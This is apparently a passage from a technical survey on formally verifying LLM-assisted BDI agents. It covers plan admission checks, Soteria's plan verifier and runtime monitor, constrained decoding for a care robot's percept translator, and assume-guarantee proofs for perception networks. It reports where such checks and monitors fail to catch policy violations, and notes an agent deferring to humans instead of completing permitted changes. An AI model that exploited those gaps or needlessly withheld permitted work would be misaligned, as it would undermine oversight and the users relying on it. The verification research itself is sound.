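Suppose an engineer has changed the care robot so that it stores a refusal as `refused(anna)` until Anna accepts help. AJPF has proved that after a refusal the robot does not call for help before then. The home now wants the robot to begin each shift with a clean record, and a language model writes this plan:

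```
+!start_shift : true  <- -refused(anna).
```

The new plan never calls for help, so it can't violate the property by itself. The old plan library has also passed its check. But if Anna refuses help shortly before the shift changes, the new plan deletes her refusal, and an old plan then calls an ambulance.

A new plan's position in the library can also affect the old plans. Gwendolen normally picks the first applicable plan, so a new plan for `attend(P)` at the top of the list could prevent all three existing plans from running. At the bottom, it would never run, because the existing plans already cover every case. Putting new plans last therefore protects the agent's existing choices, but new plans could still change the beliefs those choices depend on.

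Earlier work on adaptable BDI agents restricted the changes more tightly. Stringer and colleagues build on a method by Cardoso and colleagues that replaces a failing action with other actions that have the same effects. They propose to treat each action as functional at first, as suspect once it starts to fail, and as deprecated after repeated failures. A planner changes the plan only after an action is deprecated. The agent can then compare the replacement with a declared precondition and effect, which a plan generated from AgentSpeak names lacks.

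Even a replacement action with the same effects would not preserve every property. If a planner replaces `call_help(anna)` with `message_nurse(anna)`, a property that restricts only `call_help` becomes trivially true, and the robot may message the nurse over Anna's objections. Someone has to restate the property to cover both actions. Stringer and colleagues also warn that some systems, such as drones, can't safely learn from failure and should make a controlled stop instead.

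### What the agent does while it waits

A request to a language model can take many seconds, so Ciatto and colleagues recommend suspending only the intention that needs the plan. The agent can then continue with its other intentions and react to events. The same approach would work while a model checker runs, but the wait could be much longer, up to several days for an agent like the ethical layer of Bremner and colleagues.

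Plans need to go through admission one at a time, so that the checker tests each one together with those already admitted. Suppose the care robot requests two plans in parallel. One adds the belief `night_mode` when the robot prepares for the night, and the other mutes the alarm if the robot believes `night_mode`. If the checker tests each plan only with the old library, the first does nothing dangerous and the second never runs. With both in the library, the robot mutes the alarm every night. If the muting plan were checked first, it would fail the requirement that every belief has a source. If it were checked after the other plan had been admitted, the checker would find the muted alarm.

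The agent also needs a fallback in case no plan arrives. A care robot could have a verified one that calls a human carer whenever an urgent goal has had no plan for more than a few seconds. A recovery shield could suspend a plan after admission, but it provides no fallback when a plan is missing.

### Deriving plans from a model of the environment

If the agent has no time to wait, a tool can prepare its plans before the agent runs. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) presents one such tool, ATLantis, which does not use a language model. ATL describes what groups of agents can bring about. The formula `⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ` means that the agents in group A have a strategy that eventually makes φ true, whatever the other agents do.

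ATLantis takes a model of the environment and a goal written as such a formula. It passes these to MCMAS, a model checker for this logic, together with one possible state of the agent's knowledge. If MCMAS finds a strategy, ATLantis turns it into an AgentSpeak plan whose context describes that state of knowledge. It repeats this for every other possible state of knowledge, so exactly one plan applies, whatever the agent knows at run time.

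The test case was a game in which two agents must meet at a treasure and mine it together. The grid has four rows and three columns, and an agent may be unsure of both agents' positions. What it knows about a row is a set of possible values, of which there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15, leaving out the empty set. For a column there are 2³ − 1 = 7. With a row and a column for each agent, this gives

`15 × 7 × 15 × 7 = 11,025`

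plans, which ATLantis generated in just under five minutes. A fifth row would increase the number to 47,089. Léveillé has not tested the tool on anything larger than this game.

These plans can have more than a guarantee relative to the agent's beliefs, because the model describes how actions change the environment. But every mistake in the model carries over to the plans, and the model must be deterministic. MCMAS also allows only one agent to be uncertain and assumes that the others know everything.

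The guarantee is even weaker when the agent is uncertain. In Léveillé's account, a goal counts as achievable even if the right action differs between two situations that the agent can't tell apart. If MCMAS finds no strategy for a range of possible values, ATLantis picks specific values from the range and uses a strategy that worked for them, so the plan may suit only one of the situations the agent considers possible. The agent can recover from a wrong guess because it chooses a new plan whenever its knowledge changes. In the published game, one agent's plan at one point makes it walk into the edge of the grid and stay where it is.

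ATLantis plans are not ready to be added to another agent's library either, because each one begins by dropping all of the agent's current intentions. This works for a player with a single goal, but it could make the care robot cancel a call for help.

### A plan language designed for verification

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model as the planner but makes it write plans in a language that a verifier can check. The system is for agents that call software tools, for example to change airline bookings, and is not a BDI architecture. A plan consists of states and transitions. Each transition may call a tool and has a guard, a condition on earlier results that must hold before the agent may take the transition.

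Before the agent calls any tool, Soteria translates the plan into conditions for Dafny, an automatic program verifier. At every state s, it keeps a formula Σ(s) that describes all the values the plan's variables could have there. It then checks three things:

- **Tool contracts.** `Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P`, so that whenever guard g lets the agent call a tool, the tool's precondition P holds.
- **Progress.** Σ(s) must be satisfiable, since otherwise the plan contains a dead branch. Also `Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ`, so that at least one way forward is always open.
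- **Policy.** Every complete path through the plan must obey the organisation's rules.

One airline rule says that the agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. Here c and c′ are tool calls, and ≺ means "happens before":

`∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: No_Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true`

In one example, a plan looks up the reservation, confirms that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and cancels. Dafny rejects the plan because no path includes the check for flown segments. The planner receives the error and tries again, up to eight times.

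The progress checks would also expose some faults in generated BDI plans. They would flag a branch that needs the impossible belief `path_clear(D)` as dead. The repaired grid plan would fail the check that a way forward is always open, because it has no option when home and an obstacle lie in the same direction. But Soteria accepts only plans without loops, so it could not check the exploring agent's third plan, which loops by calling `reach` again. AJPF can handle loops, including the care robot's rounds.

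He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models and recorded no policy violations, partly because a runtime monitor blocked any tool call that would break a rule. Without the monitor, verification reduced violations on the airline tasks only from 13 to 10 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 for Gemini 3 Flash. Some plans had not passed every check within the retry limit, and the language model that carried out the plans could also depart from them. A BDI interpreter executes plans as written, so verifying plans should prevent more violations in a BDI agent than it did in this experiment.

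The absence of violations means only that none of the 98 rules the team had formalised was broken. A language model drafted many of these rules and people checked them, but He and colleagues still had to correct some and add others while auditing the results.

Verified plans also helped the agents finish their work, although by how much depended on the task:

| Tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 | Completed without a violation, Soteria | Best alternative |
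|---|---|---|
| Airline | 88.0% | 56.0% |
| Retail | 90.4% | 46.5% |
| Files and documents | 18.6% | 11.6% |

On the retail tasks, Opus without a plan often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human instead of making the change. A plan specified when to act. On the file and document tasks, Opus without a plan completed 30.2 per cent if violations are ignored. Soteria was safer but finished fewer tasks. In five repeats of the airline test with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent and the best alternative 48.0, a difference too small to separate them reliably.

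Ready-made sub-plans made verification much easier. Each one covers a standard procedure, such as cancelling a booking, and has its own proof. The planner only has to combine them, and the verifier uses each sub-plan's contract without analysing its steps. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 planning attempts eventually produced a verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without them. On the airline tasks, the planner took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model, and rarely more than eight seconds.

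A similar library of verified procedures could shorten the wait for a BDI agent, but each procedure would need a contract stating which beliefs it may change. Otherwise a parent plan could call `start_shift` without anyone noticing that `start_shift` deletes the belief that Anna refused.

Soteria also lets a plan call a language model for a judgement, such as which flights to offer. The plan includes a condition that the answer must meet, for example that every flight has enough seats. Dafny assumes the condition holds, and the system tests it when the plan runs. A flight with enough seats would still pass even if it left at a time the customer can't travel. The language model's role here is much like that of the care robot's translator, with a limited check on its output.

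### Whether the agent can carry out its actions

A plan can satisfy every safety property and still fail because one of its actions is impossible when the agent tries it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) measures how often language models write plans with this flaw. The 50 test tasks were written in PDDL, a standard language for specifying what each action requires and changes, but the models were given only a description in ordinary English. A validator then checked every action against the PDDL version.

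The model wrote a complete plan in advance in half of the comparison and acted step by step in the other half. When acting step by step, it could inspect the current state at any time, but failed as soon as it tried an impossible action. The best combination of model and method solved 77.5 per cent of the solvable tasks when planning in advance, but only 40 per cent when acting step by step. Impossible actions were the main cause of failure in both cases. The step-by-step agents inspected the state before only 7.3 per cent of their actions.

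The agents that acted step by step did worse in this test, even though they could have written a complete plan first and then followed it. The result favours a design in which the agent obtains and checks a whole plan before adopting it. However, the test used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions. The researchers deliberately chose models without training in long reasoning, so current models may behave quite differently.

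Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the systems identified them as unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts. A reactive BDI agent that requests a plan for an impossible goal is therefore likely to receive one anyway. Model checking against safety properties would not reveal that the plan cannot reach the goal, because an agent can fail without doing anything forbidden.

Asking a language model to review each action did not help. With a reviewer, 66 per cent of attempts at solvable tasks ended in an impossible action, compared with 67 per cent without one. Many more attempts ran out of steps when the reviewer was used. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a sound validator that stops impossible actions before the agent takes them, but they leave open whether the agents would then recover.

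Such a validator needs to know what each action requires, which AgentSpeak programs do not state. An engineer would have to add at least these preconditions, though not a complete model of the environment. On the grid, `move(north)` requires a free cell to the north. A model checker could test whether the agent always believes this before it moves:

`□(A move(north) → B free(north))`

The plan that moves towards a perceived object also violates this property. Adding `not obstacle(D)` to its context does not fix this, because the agent may have no belief about the cell. The context would have to include `free(D)`.

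## What does restricting the model's output to a fixed vocabulary secure?

A proof about the care robot covers every combination of the listed percepts, so it applies to the running robot only if the translator stays within that list. Constrained decoding enforces this limit as the language model generates its output. This controls the output's form, but it can also change which statement the robot receives.

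### One output, token by token

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token it knows a probability, one token is picked, and the process repeats. To constrain this process, an engineer first writes a grammar that defines all permitted outputs. For a care robot that watches only Anna, it could be:

```
report  ::= "none" | fall | refusal | fall "," refusal
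fall    ::= "fallen(anna)"
refusal ::= "refuses_help(anna)"
```

The restriction permits four outputs, one for each combination of percepts that AJPF tries each time the robot looks. The output `none` delivers no percept.

A program then turns the grammar into an automaton, a machine whose current state records how much of a permitted output already exists. Four things happen for each new token:

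1. The automaton lists the tokens that could continue a permitted output.
2. A mask sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. The decoder divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to one again.
4. The decoder picks a token, and the automaton moves to its next state.

Suppose Anna is on the floor and says she wants to be left alone. With the words split in a convenient way, the output could develop like this:

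| Output so far | Permitted next tokens | Token picked |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `none`, `fallen`, `refuses` | `fallen` |
| `fallen` | `(` | `(` |
| `fallen(` | `anna` | `anna` |
| `fallen(anna` | `)` | `)` |
| `fallen(anna)` | `,` or the end of the output | `,` |
| `fallen(anna),` | `refuses` | `refuses` |

After this, the rest of `refuses_help(anna)` is forced. Some software inserts forced tokens without running the model. This is probably why one engine in Geng, Cooper and colleagues' (2025) *JSONSchemaBench* cut the median time per token from 15.4 to 6.4 milliseconds on one set of tasks.

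A model's tokens don't always match the symbols of a grammar. For example, a model may have a single token for `a)`, and a mask that allows only `)` forces it to split the text in an unusual way. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such mismatches can lower accuracy considerably. Constrained decoding also needs access to the token probabilities, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out, so a care home that uses a commercial model may have to rely on the provider's own version.

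### What the proof gains

If the software enforces the grammar correctly and the output is complete, every output parses and every percept is one that AJPF has examined. The robot never receives `unsteady(anna)` or a misspelt name. The belief-relative guarantee then covers the running robot, however badly the model interprets its input.

The software doesn't always enforce the whole grammar. Geng and colleagues tested six systems on about 10,000 schemas, which are descriptions of permitted data structures. They distinguish schemas that a system accepts, those for which its outputs passed the tests, and those it enforces exactly. Testing a limited number of outputs can't establish exact enforcement. For the care robot, ordinary code can easily solve this problem by comparing each finished output with the four permitted strings.

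The grammar and the model checker's environment must also contain the same percepts. If a resident called Ben moves in and someone adds him only to the grammar, `fallen(ben)` will parse, but the proof will not cover it. An engineer can avoid this by generating both files from a single list.

A grammar can also enforce some assumptions about combinations of percepts. The ethical layer of Bremner and colleagues could fail to choose a task when its comparisons were circular. If a grammar required a language model to rank three tasks in one list, such as `b,c,a`, the ranking could not be circular, though the order could still be wrong.

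Forcing a model's output to satisfy an assumption does not make that assumption true of the environment. If a grammar prohibited reporting the grid agent's target and an obstacle in the same direction, and the target was a cup on a table, the model would have to omit either the cup or the table. The proof would still apply, but the agent might walk into the table if the model omitted it.

### How masking changes the answer

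Suppose Anna is holding on to the furniture and, without the mask, the model would produce `unsteady(anna)` with a probability of 70 per cent, `fallen(anna)` with 24 per cent and `none` with 6 per cent. The mask blocks `unsteady` at the first token. Dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.30, gives 80 per cent for `fallen(anna)` and 20 per cent for `none`.

The permitted tokens share the blocked probability in proportion to the probabilities they already had, so it does not go to the statement closest in meaning. The probability after masking is also a misleading measure of confidence. A gate like the one in HADD that required 75 per cent confidence would accept the fall if it used this probability, although the model had given the fall only 24 per cent before masking.

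A different distortion arises when a permitted output and a forbidden one begin with the same token. Suppose Anna is asleep in her chair, and the model would produce these outputs:

| Output | Without a grammar | Permitted outputs in their original proportions | With token-by-token masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fallen_asleep(anna)` | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| `none` | 30% | 75% | 30% |
| `refuses_help(anna)` | 8% | 20% | 8% |
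| `fallen(anna)` | 2% | 5% | 62% |

The first token is `fallen` with a probability of 62 per cent, and the mask allows it because the vocabulary includes `fallen(anna)`. The model would almost always continue with `_asleep`, but the mask allows only `(` next. The robot then records that Anna has fallen and calls for help. Similarly, `refuses_dinner(anna)` could become `refuses_help(anna)`, which could delay help for a resident who has fallen.

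Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this effect with a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90 per cent of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepted only `00000` and every five-digit string starting with 1. Under this grammar, only 30 per cent of the outputs ended in 1, because any output that started with 0 had to be `00000`.

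In the third column of the table, the probabilities of any two permitted outputs keep their original ratio. *AdapTrack* (2025) sets this as the aim of constrained decoding. Park and colleagues' algorithm approaches it by recording how much probability each beginning loses to forbidden endings and adjusting later samples. Out of 2,000 samples per task, the algorithm got 1,588 correct on one programming task, compared with 12 under ordinary masking, but only 69 on another, compared with 363 under masking. A robot interpreting a new sentence also can't wait for thousands of samples.

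With only four permitted outputs, a simpler solution is to calculate the model's probability for each complete output and rescale the four probabilities to sum to 1. This gives the third column exactly, but it becomes impractical for long lists of outputs, since 20 independent predicates have more than a million combinations.

### Does a fixed format lower accuracy?

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that format restrictions often reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks. On school mathematics problems, LLaMA 3 8B scored 75.1 per cent in free text and 48.9 per cent when the prompt prescribed a JSON schema. Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On another task, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put its answer before its reasoning when the JSON setting was on, so the reasoning could not help it find the answer.

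The restrictions did less harm on classification, where the model chooses from a fixed list, and sometimes they helped. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better with the JSON setting when choosing among 49 diseases. The care robot's translator also chooses from a list, so this result is more relevant to it than the mathematics scores are.

Later studies disagree about whether to blame the prompt or the mask:

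- Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open models on three reasoning tasks. Asking for a format cost an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it cost another 1.6. Most recent closed models lost little or nothing when merely asked for a format, but GPT-5.4 nano did much worse when the provider's software enforced formats other than JSON.
- *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports that on a set of mathematics problems the prompt cost between 0.2 and 5.2 points. It attributes most of the loss to masking when the permitted tokens have little probability to begin with.
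- Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, kept the prompt and the expected format the same in both conditions, and found that constrained decoding matched or improved accuracy. Excluding impossible answers, such as those with the wrong number of letters, helped most, with gains of up to 17.4 per cent.

These results may be compatible. A prompt that describes the format makes the permitted tokens more likely, so the mask has less to remove. The studies also used different models, tasks and grammars, so their averages do not predict the effect on a particular translator.

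Nguyen and colleagues also give a proof that masking can't reduce the probability of the correct answer, provided that the grammar permits it. If Zₜ is the probability of all permitted tokens at step t, then a permitted output Y has the new probability

`P_masked(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)`

No Z is greater than one, so the result is never smaller than P(Y). The same is true of every wrong answer the grammar permits. In the example of Anna asleep, the correct output `none` stays at 30 per cent, while `fallen(anna)` rises from 2 to 62 per cent. This happens because the permitted tokens after `fallen` have a combined probability of only about 3 per cent.

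Masking does no harm here by Nguyen and colleagues' measure, which counts both `fallen_asleep(anna)` and `fallen(anna)` as wrong. But the difference matters a lot for the robot, because ordinary code would recognise `fallen_asleep(anna)` as invalid and could query the model again, while `fallen(anna)` looks like a genuine report of a fall. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this second case "wrong answer, valid schema" and describes it as more worrying than invalid output.

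### Other ways to stay within the list

Instead of using constrained decoding, the system could let the model write freely and have a parser discard everything that isn't on the list. The proof would still apply because the agent would receive only percepts that AJPF has examined.

Asking the model again after each invalid output is rejection sampling, which keeps the original proportions between valid outputs. In the example of Anna asleep, 40 per cent of outputs are valid, so the robot would need 2.5 attempts on average, and 75 per cent of accepted outputs would be `none`. If only one output in a thousand were valid, it would need a thousand attempts on average. The software therefore needs a limit on attempts, and the agent needs a plan for when that limit is reached. Without such a plan, a discarded output has the same effect as `none`, and the robot keeps watch.

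Another option is to replace an unknown predicate with the nearest known one, using embeddings as ChatBDI does to find vocabulary items. Every output would then be usable, but the nearest predicate may mean something different. For example, `unsteady(anna)` might well be replaced with `fallen(anna)`, although someone who is unsteady has not necessarily fallen. Requiring a minimum similarity would filter out some of these errors, but an engineer would have to choose the threshold by testing.

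The model could also reason in free text before giving a constrained answer. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can matter. A language model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation per token. If the grammar permits only a finite list of answers, the model can't write out intermediate steps. Assuming a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity, it then can't solve some problems that it could solve step by step, such as determining whether a path connects two points in a network.

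In CRANE, the grammar takes effect when the model writes a start marker and stops at an end marker. One test was to translate English statements into first-order logic, which is close to a translator's task. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Method | Valid logic | Correct translation |
|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning, no grammar | 57.1% | 32.0% |
| Grammar throughout | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| CRANE | 85.7% | 46.3% |

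CRANE increased the number of correct translations but not the number of valid ones, and only slightly more than half of its valid translations were correct. Some outputs were still invalid, so a robot using CRANE would need to check the finished answer and deliver only the constrained part as percepts. Asking for the answer in a second request avoids relying on the model to write the start marker. Lee and colleagues found that separating reasoning from formatting in this way recovered most of the lost accuracy, although it takes longer.

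### Permitting "unknown" and "none of these"

The first grammar gives the model no way to report that Anna mumbled, or that she clearly said something that no predicate covers. These cases need different outputs. "Unknown" means that the model can't tell whether a listed predicate holds. "None of these" means that it noticed something potentially important outside the list, such as Anna saying that she feels dizzy. A revised grammar could include both:

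```
report ::= "fall=" value ", refusal=" value ", other=" flag
value  ::= "yes" | "no" | "unknown"
flag   ::= "yes" | "no"
```

Ordinary code turns these fields into percepts. For example, `fall=no` becomes `not_fallen(anna)`, `refusal=unknown` becomes `unclear_refusal(anna)`, and `other=yes` becomes `unlisted(anna)`. The answer `refusal=no` produces no percept. Six possible percepts give 64 combinations, but the grammar permits only 18. AJPF can leave out the rest because the translator can't produce them.

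A model may not choose an option like `None` when it should. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave three small open models user requests with ten tool names and the option `None`. No tool was suitable for half of the requests. Restricting the output to these eleven choices, instead of allowing free text, lowered the smallest model's rate of correct `None` answers by 29.5 percentage points in English. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the rate fell by 8.8 points in English and showed no clear change in Korean. All three models became better at choosing a tool when one was suitable.

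The restriction also cut off the models' explanations, which accounts for part of the loss. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after the first line lowered the score by 20.0 points, and adding the grammar recovered 19.5, mostly by making unreadable answers readable. Larger models may behave differently, but the experiment shows that permitting `None` does not ensure that a model will choose it.

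Software could also report "unknown" when the mask removes most of the probability. In an exploratory analysis, Lee found that the share removed at the first token predicted errors only when it exceeded about 48 per cent. Checking only the first token would miss the example of Anna asleep, where the mask removes nothing at the first token and about 97 per cent at the second.

The robot's original plans would ignore these new percepts. If the model reports `fall=unknown`, the condition `not fallen(anna)` is still true by negation as failure, and the robot keeps watch. It needs plans such as these, in this order:

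```
+!attend(P) : fallen(P) & refuses_help(P)                    <- ask_again(P).
+!attend(P) : fallen(P) & unclear_refusal(P) & not asked(P)  <- +asked(P); ask_again(P).
+!attend(P) : fallen(P) & not refuses_help(P)                <- call_help(P).
+!attend(P) : not_fallen(P) & not unlisted(P)                <- keep_watch(P).
+!attend(P) : true                                           <- alert_carer(P).
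```

If Anna has fallen and her answer is unclear, the robot asks once more and then calls for help unless she refuses. Another plan must remove `asked(P)` when the incident is over. The last plan alerts a carer if the robot can't tell whether Anna has fallen, she said something outside the list, or the translator delivers nothing.

The robot now needs positive evidence before it keeps watch, so an engineer could try to prove

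`□(A keep_watch(anna) → B not_fallen(anna))`

As with the earlier properties, the percepts must stay fixed until the next action, and a Gwendolen version must finish updating its beliefs before it chooses a plan.

The extra caution could produce many alerts. If the robot checks on Anna once a minute and the model answers `fall=unknown` 2 per cent of the time, carers receive about 29 alerts a day for her alone and may start to ignore them. Waiting for two unclear answers in a row would reduce this to fewer than one a day if the answers were independent, but they probably aren't, because a room too dark for the camera at one check is likely to be too dark a minute later.

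## What can be proved about the world when the agent's beliefs may be false?

A grammar can restrict the translator to listed percepts, but a listed percept can still be false. The translator may output `fallen(anna)` while Anna is asleep in her chair. The belief-relative guarantees described so far still hold, because they don't depend on whether Anna has actually fallen. The care home also wants to know whether residents who fall get help, and how much anyone can prove about that depends on the property being verified.

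### Three classes of property

| Class | Example for the care robot | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Holds for every combination of percepts | The robot calls for help only if it believes that Anna has fallen | A fixed vocabulary and plan library |
| Holds if certain percepts are true | The robot never calls for help while Anna is refusing it | An assumption about the translator |
| No assumption about percepts is enough | An ambulance reaches Anna within fifteen minutes | Premises about telephones, roads and ambulance crews |

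A property that holds for every combination of percepts still holds whatever errors the translator makes, because AJPF has already checked every sequence of listed percepts, true or false. However, the proof no longer applies if someone adds a predicate or a plan.

Some of these properties are about actions, not beliefs. If AJPF proves `□¬A unlock(cabinet)`, the robot never sends the command to unlock the medicine cabinet, whatever percepts the translator produces. If the lock opens only on this command, the proof also guarantees that the robot never unlocks the actual cabinet. When a requirement depends on doubtful percepts, an engineer can use a property of this kind instead. She can't prove that the robot never calls against Anna's wishes, but she can write the plans so that the robot always announces a call before it dials, and prove this order for every combination of percepts. Anna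 would then have a chance to object, although the translator might mistranslate her objection too.

An engineer can test whether better percepts would help by assuming a perfect translator and checking the property again. If the property still fails, the cause may be outside the robot, such as a delayed ambulance, or in the robot's plans. For example, even with a perfect translator, the original robot calls for help once Anna has refused and fallen silent, so it needs a plan that stores her refusal.

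### The rule that joins two components

Assume-guarantee reasoning deals with properties that hold only if certain percepts are true. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write its basic statement as a triple:

`⟨A, M, P⟩`

Here A is an assumption, M a component and P a property. The triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The simplest rule for joining two components, M₁ and M₂, has two premises above the line and a conclusion below it:

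```
⟨A, M₁, P⟩      ⟨true, M₂, A⟩
-------------------------------
      ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩
```

The symbol ∥ means that the components run together. If M₁ has property P under assumption A, and M₂ meets A without any assumption of its own, then the whole system has P. For the care robot, M₁ is the symbolic core and the effects of its actions, and M₂ is the camera, the microphone and the translator. When a property holds for every combination of percepts, A is `true`, and no proof about M₂ is needed.

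The search-and-rescue proof follows the same pattern, where A is its premises about the sensors and the survivor. In the method of Dennis and colleagues, changing the agent requires running the model checker again, but new knowledge about the environment changes only the premises.

### What the care robot needs from its translator

Let F mean that Anna has actually fallen, and R that she is actually refusing help. Consider one round of the robot's watch, with the percepts fixed until it acts. Its three plans then give

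`call ↔ B fallen(anna) ∧ ¬B refuses_help(anna)`

where `call` stands for the action `call_help(anna)`. This holds for every combination of percepts.

The home's first requirement is that a fallen person who has not refused gets help, or `F ∧ ¬R → call`. Replacing `call` with the condition above gives the assumption:

`F ∧ ¬R → B fallen(anna) ∧ ¬B refuses_help(anna)`

The call is guaranteed if the translator never misses a fall and never reports a refusal that Anna did not make. For help to arrive, the telephone must also work and somebody must answer, and no assumption about percepts can guarantee either.

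The home also requires that the robot never calls for help against a refusal, or `R → ¬call`. The same replacement gives

`R → B refuses_help(anna) ∨ ¬B fallen(anna)`

A translator that never misses a refusal meets this condition, whatever errors it makes about falls. If it wrongly reports a fall while Anna sits at the table refusing help, the robot asks her again and does not call. The formula requires slightly less, because a missed refusal does no harm unless the translator also reports a fall.

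The translator has four possible outputs, and Anna can be in four situations:

| What is true of Anna | Outputs that satisfy both requirements |
|---|---|
| Fallen, not refusing | `fallen(anna)` alone |
| Fallen, refusing | Any output except `fallen(anna)` alone |
| Not fallen, refusing | Any output except `fallen(anna)` alone |
| Not fallen, not refusing | Any output |

Of the 16 combinations of situation and output, 11 satisfy both requirements, but only four of those are correct translations. The other seven are errors that are tolerable, at least under these two requirements.

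Overall accuracy is therefore the wrong measure of a translator. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 recordings, Anna sits quietly in 950, has fallen and does not refuse help in 30, and has fallen and refuses help in 20. A translator that always answers `none` is right in 95 per cent of recordings, but the robot never calls for anyone. Another translator wrongly reports a refusal in 200 of the quiet recordings and makes no other mistakes. It is right in only 80 per cent of recordings, but the robot meets both requirements in all of them, because when no fall is reported it keeps watch, whether or not it believes she refuses help.

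The assumption is only as good as the requirements behind it. These two requirements allow the robot to call an ambulance for a resident who is quietly reading, so the home would probably add a requirement that it call only for people who have fallen. False reports of falls would then matter too, and the number of acceptable combinations would drop from 11 to 10.

### Computing the weakest assumption

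The premise about M₂ is the difficult one when M₂ contains a neural network. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes three ways to handle such a component: verify the network with a model of its sensor, specify a contract for it, or replace it with a probabilistic model. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that direct verification scales only to networks of modest size. They instead leave the network out of the proof and calculate what it would have to do for the proof to hold.

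Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along an airport taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, takes a camera picture and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it. M₁ contains the controller, which turns estimates into steering commands, and a model of how the aircraft moves. M₂ contains the camera and TaxiNet. The two exchange only the aircraft's actual positions and TaxiNet's estimates, which the team divided into a small number of ranges.

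The team wanted the weakest assumption, which a perception system meets if and only if the aircraft stays safe with it. Any stronger assumption would reject some perception systems that are safe. They computed it in these steps:

1. They checked M₁ with perfect estimates and found no violations, so the controller itself was sound.
2. They let the estimates take any value at any time, and marked every state in which the aircraft breaks a safety rule as an error.
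3. They worked backwards and also marked states from which an error could follow before the network's next estimate.
4. They treated a sequence of exchanges as an error if it could lead to one, even if it could also end safely.
5. They removed all the errors. The remaining sequences are the assumption.

The result is a small automaton that accepts safe sequences:

| Possible network outputs | States in M₁ | States in the assumption | Time |
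|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 seconds |
| 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 seconds |
| 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 seconds |

These figures are for a version of the assumption that mentions only the estimates. A second version also mentions the actual positions, and the team extracted rules for single pictures from it. For example, if the aircraft is to the right of the line and points to the right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable: the correct one, "in the centre and pointing right", and "on the right and pointing straight ahead". All three make the controller turn left. A network that satisfies every rule meets the assumption, and engineers can test each rule on labelled pictures without needing whole journeys. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses these rules to work out requirements for the network.

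The team did not prove that TaxiNet meets the assumption, and considers such a proof infeasible. They propose a run-time monitor that aborts the operation when the estimates leave the sequences the assumption permits. This keeps the aircraft safe in the model, but if it runs long enough, the monitor will almost certainly abort the operation. In a simulation based on 11,108 pictures, the probability that TaxiNet had violated the assumption rose towards 1 as the journey grew longer, though it rose more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

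A monitor that receives only estimates can work here because, in the team's model, the aircraft starts at a known position and responds to each command in exactly one way. The estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine the aircraft's position, so the monitor can calculate the true position without measuring it. If a real aircraft slipped on a wet taxiway, its position would gradually diverge from the calculated one.

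The care robot's commands, by contrast, do not determine whether Anna falls or what she wants. If the assumption may mention only the translator's outputs, no sequence of outputs guarantees that the robot meets both requirements. Anna could be refusing at any moment, so the robot can be sure of meeting the requirement about refusals only if it never calls, but she could also have fallen without refusing, so the requirement about falls forces it to always call. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that an assumption over estimates alone can be empty in this way. For the care robot, a usable assumption has to mention Anna's actual state, which the robot cannot observe directly.

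### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption depends only on the rest of the system, so it is the same for every network. A perception contract also describes what a particular perception system actually does. For each true state x, the contract M gives a set M(x) of observations that the system may return. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

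- **Conformance.** In every state and every environmental condition under consideration, the real perception system returns an observation in M(x).
- **Correctness.** The whole system meets its safety requirement even if perception may return any observation in M(x).

If the sets are very large, the perception system conforms easily, but the information is too vague for any controller to be safe. Very small sets make safety easy to prove, but the perception system does not conform to them.

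Li and colleagues build contracts from data. They sample true states and conditions, run the perception system on each, and record what it returns. Regression then estimates the typical observation for each state, which becomes the centre of M(x). A second regression chooses a radius large enough to include a given share of the observations. To estimate the rate of conformance to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong, they use

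`n = −ln δ / (2ε²)`

samples. With ε = 1 per cent and δ = 0.1 per cent, this gives about 34,500. Strictly, the calculation needs samples that played no part in building the contract, because a contract fits its own data better than new data.

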